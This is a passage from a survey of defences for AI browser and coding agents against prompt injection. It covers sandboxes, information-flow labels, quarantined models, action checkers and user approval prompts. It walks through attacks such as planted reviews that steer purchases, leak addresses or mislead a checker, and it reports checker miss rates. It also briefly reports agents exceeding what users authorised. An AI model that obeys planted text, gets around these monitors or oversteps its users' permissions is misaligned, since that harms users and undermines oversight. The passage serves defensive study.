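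|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

When pages contained malicious pop-ups, the agent completed about five times as many tasks with Prismata as without it, because the pop-ups no longer diverted it. On clean pages, it completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, or about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata.

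The team also tried adaptive attacks on 20 tasks. The attacks succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without Prismata, depending on the type of pop-up, and in none with it. But pop-up advertisements are an easy test for Prismata, because few tasks need them and it can remove them entirely. The agent needs the reviews to order the coffee maker, so Prismata has to leave the planted review where the agent can read it. We can learn little about this harder situation from the team's WASP results, because only one of 42 end-to-end attacks succeeded even without Prismata, and none did with it.

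To check the labels, a security expert spent about an hour on each of 20 pages, deciding what the agent should be able to access. For all six models tested, the expert agreed with the model on more than 93% of the elements it had left available, and the highest figure was 98.7%. The elements they disagreed on could matter a great deal if they included a link to the account settings.

This labelling adds time and cost. On the set of 20 tasks, model requests took about 1,650 seconds without Prismata and about 4,130 seconds with it. Their estimated cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata saved money by reusing labels for parts of pages it had already processed.

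### Who has to describe the website

ceLLMate depends on site owners, or on third parties willing to do the work for them. Somebody has to write a sitemap, write policies for its actions and update both when the site changes. Meng and colleagues built a GitLab sitemap with 51 entries by hand. They expect site owners to cooperate because they want to protect their users and already maintain similar security information, such as Content-Security-Policy headers. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, is less optimistic and gives the same header as an example of a protection that sites have adopted slowly and incompletely. Zingrillo and colleagues add that sites that earn money by showing advertisements to people may not want to make things easier for agents.

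Other proposals need similar cooperation. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, in which a site states what agents may click or submit and when a person must confirm. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing clicks with named functions that have defined inputs and outputs. A policy could then refer directly to placing an order, as it can to sending a message with an email tool, but somebody would have to build and maintain the functions for each site.

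Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler, MESA, that explores a site and drafts a sitemap. In one benchmark, its uncorrected drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks. People would still need to review the drafts and keep them up to date.

Prismata uses a labelling model, so it can work on a site whose owner has done nothing to support it, but the labels can be wrong. Iqbal points to a particular difficulty with scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, which can write content directly into a site's page. On 1,270 live pages, the browser's usual records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. That figure isn't Prismata's error rate, because Prismata relies on headings and other cues instead of those records. But Prismata can't distinguish this kind of content from the site's own unless a cue reveals its source.

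A third approach, described in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), requires much less from site owners. They mark only the areas of a page that contain content from other people, which took 15 to 30 short rules each for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. If the owner doesn't write the rules, a model can write them from a copy of the page with all the text removed, so planted text can't influence it. In tests, the model missed none of the types of untrusted content on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. The rules identify which text the sandbox should hide, but not what each button does, so they can't replace a sitemap for enforcing a spending limit.

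### When the harmful action is one the task needs

Neither ceLLMate nor Prismata can stop a planted review from influencing which product the agent buys. Suppose the review persuades the agent to buy the attacker's $45 coffee maker. ceLLMate allows the order because the total is below $50 and the agent hasn't ordered anything else. Prismata has left the "buy" button enabled because the task requires a purchase.

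A stricter policy wouldn't solve this. Both systems set the agent's permissions without information about which machine is best, because finding that out is the agent's job. So they have to allow an order for any suitable machine under $50, including the planter's. If the user named a model, a policy could refuse all the others, but then the user would already have made the choice.

Least privilege can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action when the task lets the agent decide how to use it. Meng and colleagues state that ceLLMate has this limit. An agent that needs to comment on a GitLab issue, for example, can post an abusive comment or a link to a phishing site. Meng and colleagues' 12 scripts didn't cover WASP's attacks on Reddit, most of which involve phishing or harassment through comments that the agent is allowed to post.

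Villa and Tan likewise place fake reviews outside the scope of least privilege and describe them as a moderation problem that shops had long before agents existed. The shop is in a better position to remove a fake review, since it can see who posted it and what else they have written, but an agent may be easy to steer until the shop does so.

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted reviews in an imitation online shop to try to make agents buy a particular product or do something else the attacker wanted. They tested Browser Use and NanoBrowser, each running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without added defences. When the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with Browser Use and 79% with NanoBrowser. The rates fell to 31% and 28% when the product was in a different category. When the attacker wanted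 something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%.

The attacks closest to the user's request were therefore the most successful, and they are also the hardest for a policy to block. They were also difficult to notice, because in the same-category test they disrupted the user's own task in only one run in eight with Browser Use and one in twelve with NanoBrowser.

A misleading picture can also change which product an agent chooses. In a smaller test, the team added false promotional claims to the image of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi and left the rest of the page unchanged. The agent then chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent chose it in 23% of runs.

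Keeping an agent from reading a planted review alongside the rest of the page can reduce the review's influence. Iqbal's system, INTACT, has the agent plan its actions one page element at a time, without seeing the text of any other element. Iqbal instructed the model to obey planted text and tested it on 1,091 real web pages. Attacks added a step to INTACT's plan on 12.8% of pages, compared with 73.1% for an agent that read the whole page at once. INTACT would have asked the user before carrying out any of the steps added to its plan. But an agent that considers each element separately can't compare prices or ratings, so INTACT is poorly suited to choosing the best coffee maker.

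The system from Nikolić and colleagues allows comparisons but restricts what the agent can learn from each review. It builds on *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), whose tests include a malicious review meant to stop a shopping agent from buying the product it would otherwise choose. The agent never reads the reviews, but asks a separate model about one review at a time and accepts only a simple answer, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. The malicious review can produce a false answer about itself, but it can't change the answers about other reviews.

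Suppose the agent collects a score from 1 to 5 for each review and takes the average. If the planter's machine has forty honest reviews, one planted review can raise its average by at most

(5 − 1) / 41 ≈ 0.1 points.

If a product has only three honest reviews, one planted review can shift its average rating by up to (5 − 1) / 4 = 1 point, which could easily decide the purchase. An attacker can also plant more than one review. Nikolić and colleagues found that when the agent has to pick one item from several described by strangers, an attacker could make the separate model misidentify a single item, which was enough for the agent to act on the wrong one.

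## Changing permissions according to what the model has read

ceLLMate and Prismata work out an agent's permissions from the user's request, so the agent can still buy after a planted review has persuaded it to choose the wrong machine. A sandbox can also take account of what the model has read. If an agent has seen only the user's request and the shop's own text, it can place an order freely. Once a stranger's words enter the context, the sandbox can require approval. The finer versions of this idea use information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and permits an action only if the labels of everything that may have influenced it allow it.

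### The Agents Rule of Two

The coarsest version has no labels and applies to a whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and advises developers to give an agent at most two of them in any one session:

- [A] The agent can process untrusted content.
- [B] The agent can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- [C] The agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

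The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but [C] is broader than the trifecta's third condition because it also covers changing a delivery address inside the shop.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. Removing any one property stops the theft. A developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or [B] by running it in a test environment that holds no real mail. To remove [C], the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

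Many useful tasks need all three properties. To order the coffee maker, for example, the agent reads reviews, uses a logged-in account and makes a purchase. Meta says such an agent shouldn't work autonomously but needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, a travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's details, so the user confirms every booking and deposit. Meta concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some sought-after uses, such as background processes where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

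An agent can sometimes change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The loss has to be permanent because any planted text from the web is still in the context. Shopping requires the opposite order, because the agent most needs both the account and the ability to act when it makes the purchase, after it has read the reviews.

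### A planner that never reads strangers' text

The Rule of Two treats a session as exposed as soon as the agent can read one untrusted sentence. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had already proposed a way to keep such sentences away from the model that acts. His design uses two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the design works like this:

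1. The planner requests the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The planner gives the instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete all the user's mail, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it cannot delete anything. The summary can still be false, and it could persuade the user to do something harmful, such as pasting private data into an attacker's website. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection.

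*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind found later. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested, using the email address in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the planted text. The two-model design protects the agent's choice of steps (the control flow) but not the values that pass between them (the data flow).

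### CaMeL and FIDES

DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, dates from 2025. It keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from. The planner writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and his address is in the user's last email. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
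send_email(to = address, body = "See you tomorrow")
```

CaMeL runs this program in its own interpreter, which records that `address` was derived from `message` and that `message` came from outside. The policy allows `send_email` only if the user already trusts the recipient. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask for approval before sending the email. Somebody has to write and maintain these policies.

In 2025 the team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In later tests with other models, few attacks succeeded, but the agent often couldn't finish its work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 52.6% of ordinary tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 28.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini. At most 1.8% of attacks succeeded with any of the three models.

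*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a newer system that outperforms CaMeL on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. The agent writes its programs in Haskell, whose compiler checks the type of data each function receives and the effects a program can have. A developer expresses the policy through these types. For example, a function that writes to a bibliography can require entries of a type that the agent can obtain only by fetching them from an approved database. If a program breaks the policy, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs. The agent doesn't need to plan every step in advance, because its program can inspect a result and then call another agent to decide what to do next, under the same policy or a stricter one.

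*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also lets the agent choose its actions one at a time. FIDES gives all data two labels. The integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. The planner's context also has labels, which combine those of everything the planner has read. When a tool's result would make the context's labels more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable. The planner can pass the variable on unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format.

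Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether the planner has to read the data. In a data-independent task, the same series of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Forwarding the latest email to Sam is one example, and the planner can do it entirely with hidden variables. Completing whatever is due today in a to-do app and choosing a coffee maker from its reviews are both data-dependent, because the planner can't choose its tools until it has read the items or reviews.

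With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies on, it was tested using two models from 2024. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, and using OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more. With policies off, the extra work of hiding and revealing data reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

### SPIDES: labels for the parts of a web page

FIDES needs tools that return labelled data and have predictable effects. An email tool can meet both requirements, since a message has a sender and recipients, and sending it has a single effect. A browser meets neither, because one page can mix the shop's prices with strangers' reviews and the user's address, and the effect of a click is hard to predict. Zverev and colleagues designed SPIDES to bring the same kind of control to browser agents.

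The user first lists the origins whose operators they trust. SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those origins. Each trusted operator adds labels to the HTML of its pages, and an element without its own label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. On the coffee shop's site, the labels might be:

| Part of the page | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
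| Product name and price | Trusted | Everyone |
| Customer review | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Saved delivery address | Trusted | The user and the shop |

SPIDES treats everything from an unlisted origin as untrusted and public, whatever labels its operator supplies.

The context also has an integrity label, *I*ctx, and a set of permitted readers, *R*ctx. It starts as trusted and readable by everyone. Before the planner receives a page, SPIDES compares each element's integrity *I* and readers *R* with the context's, and hides the element if

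(*I*ctx = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*ctx ⊄ *R*.

It hides any text that would make the context's label more restrictive and shows the planner a variable name, such as `[var_2]`, instead.

The planner has two tools for working with variables. The first sends the hidden text to a quarantined model and stores the answer as another variable, which leaves the context's label unchanged. The second reveals a variable to the planner. If the revealed text is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted as well, and its permitted readers shrink to

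*R*ctx ∩ *R*.

SPIDES then applies up to two conditions to each action. The integrity condition holds if neither the context nor anything the agent supplies to the action contains untrusted information. The confidentiality condition holds if the origin receiving the data is a permitted reader of both the context and every variable being sent. Which conditions matter depends on the action and its target:

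| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | None |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted origin | Integrity |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on any other origin | Integrity or confidentiality |
| Filling in a form without submitting it, on any origin | Integrity or confidentiality |
| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

If an action doesn't meet its requirement, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. It treats every click on a trusted origin as if the click might place an order, because it can't predict what a click will do or reliably detect whether the user is logged in.

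The word "or" in the table means an agent that has read only trusted text can send private data to any site. Zverev and colleagues allow this because no attacker could have influenced the decision. A model that misunderstands its user could still send an address to the wrong place, and SPIDES would not stop it.

### The coffee-maker order under SPIDES

Suppose the user trusts the coffee shop's origin, and the shop has labelled its pages as above. If the agent reads everything it might want to use, the context's label changes as follows:

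| Step | Context's integrity | Context's permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the best coffee maker under $50. | Trusted | Everyone |
| 2. The agent opens the product pages. It sees names and prices, while the reviews and the saved address are hidden. | Trusted | Everyone |
| 3. A quarantined model compares the reviews, and SPIDES stores its answer in a variable. | Trusted | Everyone |
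| 4. The agent reveals the answer. | Untrusted | Everyone |
| 5. The agent reveals the saved address. | Untrusted | The user and the shop |

If the agent stops after step 2 and chooses by price and specifications, it can add the machine to the cart and pay without asking the user. The planted review can't affect the purchase, but the agent can't use the honest reviews either. After step 4, every click in the shop needs approval, including the one that places the order.

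Once the agent has revealed the planted review, the address leak, goal (a), fails both conditions because the context is untrusted and the outside site isn't a permitted reader of the address. SPIDES therefore refers the action to the user. The agent might instead try to post the address in a public review on the shop's site. It can type the address into the review box because the shop is a permitted reader, but submitting the review requires a trusted context. This protection assumes that the shop does nothing important with text until someone submits it.

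The protection also depends on where the home address came from. In their tests, the team treated the user's request as trusted and public. If the shopper had typed their home address into such a request, an agent with an untrusted context could put it in a URL and load the attacker's page, and SPIDES would allow this without asking. Zverev and colleagues supplied login details in separate documents with their own reader labels, and a home address would need to be supplied the same way.

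Changing the delivery address, goal (b), also needs approval, because saving a new address requires a click on the shop's site, and the integrity condition forbids that click once the agent has read the review. Rules based on origins allow this change, but SPIDES can stop it because it takes account of what influenced the click.

SPIDES can't rule out goal (c), in which a planted review steers the choice of machine. If the agent picks a machine using the reviews, the user has to approve the order, but a persuasive fake review makes the machine it promotes look like a sensible choice. SPIDES can warn the user that untrusted text may have influenced the purchase, but it can't determine whether the text was true. Alternatively, the agent could show the user the quarantined model's comparison without revealing it to the planner. The user would then name a machine, and the agent could order it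 from a trusted context, but the planted review might still have distorted the comparison.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES as they did SOPGuard, by letting the attacker control any model that had read planted instructions. SPIDES blocked every attack in their benchmark, MicroNet, but the test assumed an idealised user who recognised every unsafe request for approval.

### Masking what strangers wrote

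Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), a system from Nikolić and colleagues, lets an agent score reviews without reading them. It replaces each untrusted part of a page with a placeholder, which may include a description such as "review" or "advertisement". The agent can still see the layout and the shop's own text. To learn something from a review, the agent sends a quarantined model a question about the placeholder and specifies the type of answer required. Ordinary code rejects any answer that doesn't fit the type.

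An instruction to visit an attacker's site can't reach the agent through a yes-or-no answer. Nikolić and colleagues strengthened WASP's attacks to test this, and none succeeded. If a task needs free text, such as a description of the feature requested in a GitLab issue, the user has to approve the text before the agent can read it.

UCM doesn't track how an answer influences later actions. SPIDES stores a quarantined model's answer in a variable and marks the context as untrusted if the planner reads it. UCM gives the answer directly to the agent, which keeps all its permissions. This makes reviews much easier to use, because the agent can collect forty scores and then place an order without asking. But an attacker can change what the agent does by supplying a false answer of the right type. UCM also doesn't restrict where the agent sends private data.

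Seip, Markovinović and Hein argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent. Suppose the agent checks whether a review of the honest seller's machine reports a leak, and plans to buy the other machine if it does. An attacker can decide the purchase by planting a review that changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Restricting the answer to yes or no doesn't prevent this, because the false answer also fits that restriction.

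Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. That could help an agent looking for one particular repository, but it would be less help to an agent choosing a coffee maker, because several can have good reviews without any tampering.

Seip and colleagues' own system, SA-CUA, checks an untrusted value against an independent source before the planner can read it. For example, suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends termcolor. A component that hasn't seen the post works out what would be acceptable, using only trusted sources such as the planner's own knowledge. Fixed code then checks whether the name from the post matches. No model judges the post during this check, so its text can't persuade one to accept the package.

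This works when a trusted source can supply the answer or narrow it down enough. Checking the shop's catalogue would confirm that it lists a coffee maker named in a review, but it also lists the machine promoted in the planted review. The shopper wants to know which machine works best, and the reviews may be the only source for that.

### Label creep

In SPIDES and FIDES, reading can only make the context's label more restrictive. If the agent reads one review and the user then asks it to add a packet of filters to the cart, the agent needs approval for that as well, even though the review has nothing to do with filters. This gradual loss of permissions is called label creep.

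Confidentiality labels accumulate in the same way. Suppose the agent reveals the saved delivery address, which the user and the shop may read, and then an email, which the user and the email provider may read. The permitted readers of the context become

{user, shop} ∩ {user, email provider} = {user}.

If the context is also untrusted, the agent can no longer send anything to either site without approval. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that further reading cannot lift such a block. A new session clears the label but also discards everything the agent has learned.

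### Recovering permissions

When APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, blocks an action, it returns a list of permitted ways to proceed. The agent might have to complete a required step first, get approval that covers only one exact call, or pass the data through an approved program that removes secrets. It can also avoid the problem by reading untrusted content in a temporary branch.

In the team's example, a support agent has to read a public issue page and then update an internal database. If the agent read the page itself, it would lose permission to write to the database. Instead, APPA creates a copy of the agent with the same context and label. Before the copy reads the page, the original agent specifies what the copy can return, in this case a ticket number and a severity and component, each from a fixed list. The copy returns those values, and APPA discards the rest of the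 copy's context. The original agent can then update the database.

This doesn't make the returned values true. A hijacked copy could report a trivial problem as critical, since both severities are on the list. Whoever sets up APPA must decide whether to treat such values as trusted. If they don't, the original agent's label becomes more restrictive after all. For the coffee-maker order, a copy could read the reviews and return a product number. If the shopper's policy treated that number as trusted, the purchase would need no approval, and the planted review could determine which machine is bought without the shopper noticing. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo what the copy did while running.

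Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 24 tasks from a benchmark of attacks on agents and on 20 simulated office workflows. Across three 2026 models, the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On the office workflows, an agent with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of 200 runs. It completed 35% without the list of ways to proceed and 56.5% without temporary branches. Attacks failed in those versions too, so these recovery features do much to help the agent finish tasks but add little security. The runs repeat only 44 task designs, and the office workflows aren't web browsing, so the results are weaker evidence of how often a shopping agent would get stuck.

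### Tracing which inputs mattered

Labels also spread because information-flow systems usually assume that everything in a model's input influenced its output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often wrong. In the open-source programs it examined, 12–14% of the pieces of data inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the answer. The model might ignore a piece, for example, or refuse the request.

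Sightline, a tool by Xu and colleagues, estimates which pieces of text the model used. It measures attention, which carries information between parts of a transformer model's text. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change in one piece of text can affect the output only through attention. They also prove that attention to a piece can be high even if the model doesn't use it, and can appear low even when the piece determines the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples and sets its detection threshold statistically. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 43.9–65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. In an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past an integrity policy.

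The 1% is an average, and it holds only if new prompts resemble the ones the team used to set the threshold. An attacker has reason to write text that doesn't resemble them. Sightline is therefore less certain than a deterministic limit, and one test without a successful attack doesn't show how it would perform against someone trying to hide an influence. Even a perfect version would keep the untrusted label on the coffee-maker choice, because the reviews influence it. It would remove the label from the filters if the model didn't use the reviews when it added the filters to the cart.

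### Splitting the work among agents

If one agent reads reviews and another manages the user's calendar, a label the first acquires doesn't restrict the second until the second receives information from the first. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much dividing work among agents can reduce label creep. The simulation used no language models. It generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, spread the calls over several agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent acquired the sensitive label when it made a marked call or received information from an agent that had the label. The team measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

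The share of calls that were labelled depended on how the agents were connected. In a star, all messages pass through one coordinator, which picks up labels from every agent and spreads them. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher in a star than in an ideal layout where agents exchanged only what the task required. In a ring, it was about 3 points higher. Layouts with more direct connections were closer to the ideal.

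Adding agents reduced label creep further, but it can greatly increase the number of connections that someone has to monitor. If every one of *n* agents can contact every other, there are

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

connections, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. None of these choices prevented label creep altogether, because a task that needs sensitive information has to pass it on at some point. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

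*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which protects confidentiality by checking every attempt to write or share data after an agent has read private records. When necessary, a separate model that can't see the agent's conversation compares the proposed text with the records and decides whether the text reveals any of them. In one attack, someone asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent included private details. FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%. Shim and colleagues used ordinary requests in these attacks and excluded prompt injection, so the result doesn't show whether planted text could fool the separate model.

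### When the labels are wrong

All these systems enforce their rules with fixed code, but the rules can fail if the labels are wrong. SPIDES depends above all on site operators to label their pages correctly and update the labels when the pages change. It treats any unlabeled element on a trusted site as trusted and public. If the coffee shop forgot to mark its reviews, the planner would receive the planted review in full, and the context would remain trusted. The agent could then change the delivery address without anyone's approval. If the shop forgot to restrict the saved address, SPIDES would treat it as public.

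The user's list of trusted origins can also be wrong. If the user leaves out a shop where they have an account, SPIDES ignores the shop's labels and treats the account details as public. If they add an attacker's site, the attacker can label planted text as trusted. A flaw that lets an attacker insert code into a trusted page would have the same effect.

Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers, and don't expect the extra work to be a great burden. Iqbal's point that sites adopted earlier web protections slowly and incompletely is a reason to doubt this. Even correct labels can't specify that a shop's delivery department may read an address but the shop's other customers may not, because SPIDES identifies readers by origin.

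Models can write the labels instead, with mixed results. Seip and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B produce masking rules as UCM does, and the rules left 44.1% of strangers' free text visible. Nikolić and colleagues had found far fewer omissions, but with a different model, different pages and a different way of counting. SA-CUA hides the whole page and reveals only the parts that its rules identify as the operator's own, so a missing rule hides useful content rather than exposing the agent to an attack. With the same Qwen model, it left none of the strangers' free text visible.

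## Checking an action with a second model or the user

Fixed code can detect that a stranger's review may have influenced an order, as SPIDES does, but it can't determine whether the user would still want the order. A sandbox can have a second model, the user, or both check this.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In Chrome's agent, a planner reads pages and chooses each action. The User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that checks the action before the browser carries it out. Going by Parker's description, it would deal with the planted review's delivery change roughly like this:

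1. The planner reads the review and proposes saving a new address in the shop account.
2. The Critic receives metadata about the proposed action, but no unfiltered page content.
3. It judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Buying a coffee maker doesn't call for a new saved address, so it should veto the change.
4. The Critic sends feedback to the planner, which works out a different next step.
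5. If the Critic keeps rejecting the planner's proposals, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The review may have manipulated the planner, but its text never reaches the Critic directly. Google based this separation partly on the two-model design and CaMeL. The review may still influence the Critic indirectly, because the planner fills in the details of the action after reading the page.

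The Critic also lacks facts that appear only on the page. If the shop asks for a delivery address at checkout, entering one serves the user's goal, so the Critic can catch an attacker's address only if it has the correct one to compare it with. Like ceLLMate, it cannot detect the steered choice.

The browser can reliably enforce a veto, but the model that decides when to issue one can be wrong. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that the Critic vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly". Neither he nor Parker gives an error rate.

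### How often a second model is wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for similar checks in their coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls, where planted text would appear. It also removes Claude's explanations, in case they persuade the checker to approve something harmful.

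If a file tells Claude to send the user's passwords to a web address, the checker never sees the file. It can still block the action, because the user didn't ask for it. But if the user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels a job with a particular number, the checker can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or invented it.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, but that request didn't authorise overwriting the project's history. A checker could similarly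 treat a shopper's request for fast delivery as consent to a change of address.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks actions that would cross the boundary of the Codex sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it caught 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack. It caught 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses minor. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the team doesn't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

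Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested agents with and without such checks on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, some of them in a browser, and ran each scenario ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Against three Claude models, the rate was 0.09% without the checker and zero with it. The Claude models resisted almost every attack unaided, so it is hard to judge from their results how much the checker helps.

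### What makes an agent stop and ask

The other option is to ask the user. A prompt can protect the user only if the software recognises that it should appear, and products decide this in different ways:

| Product | Trigger | How the product detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Opening a sensitive site, such as a bank or a medical site | Fixed list of sites |
| Chrome | Signing in with Google Password Manager | The browser's own sign-in step |
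| Chrome | Making a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential action | Model's judgement |
| ChatGPT's agent | Working on certain sensitive sites, where the user has to watch | The site the agent is on |
| ChatGPT's agent | Making a purchase or sending certain messages | Model's judgement, following written instructions |

A fixed list of sites works no matter how persuasive a page is, but it covers only the sites on it. An ordinary coffee shop's site probably isn't on Chrome's list, so the user is prompted before paying there only if a model recognises the payment. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" at such moments. Berschadski, writing for business customers, presents the pause as a firm requirement before submitting payments, finalising contracts and sending mass emails.

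The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models with and without written confirmation instructions, on workplace tasks with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The instructions reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. They didn't reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. These tests mostly measure carelessness, so they don't establish how well the instructions would work against text planted by an attacker.

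The instructions also need revision as agents change. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously and start some work on their own. Early testing found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive disclosures and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

Claude in Chrome lets the user choose how often it asks for approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, one mode asks before each action, another has Claude review its own actions for safety, and a third does neither. The self-review mode is the default when the extension runs as a Claude Cowork session. In every mode, Claude must ask before it grants an authorisation, changes permission settings or enters potentially sensitive information. Recognising sensitive information takes judgement, so at least that check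 probably depends on a model. Claude isn't allowed to make purchases, so the shopper would have to place the coffee-maker order themselves.

### Approval fatigue

Users approved 97% of Claude Code prompts in Anthropic's August 2026 figures, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention to some requests than to others.

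To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's checker blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

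The testers caught six commands that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

The 13.6% may not apply to people doing their own work, because the testers were not protecting their own files and Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers' low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, since they had as little at stake at the beginning as at the end.

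People do much better when they are looking for threats. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, though 7% of players approved everything. But the players knew it was a test, and about a third of the commands were threats. In ordinary work, a user may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one appears.

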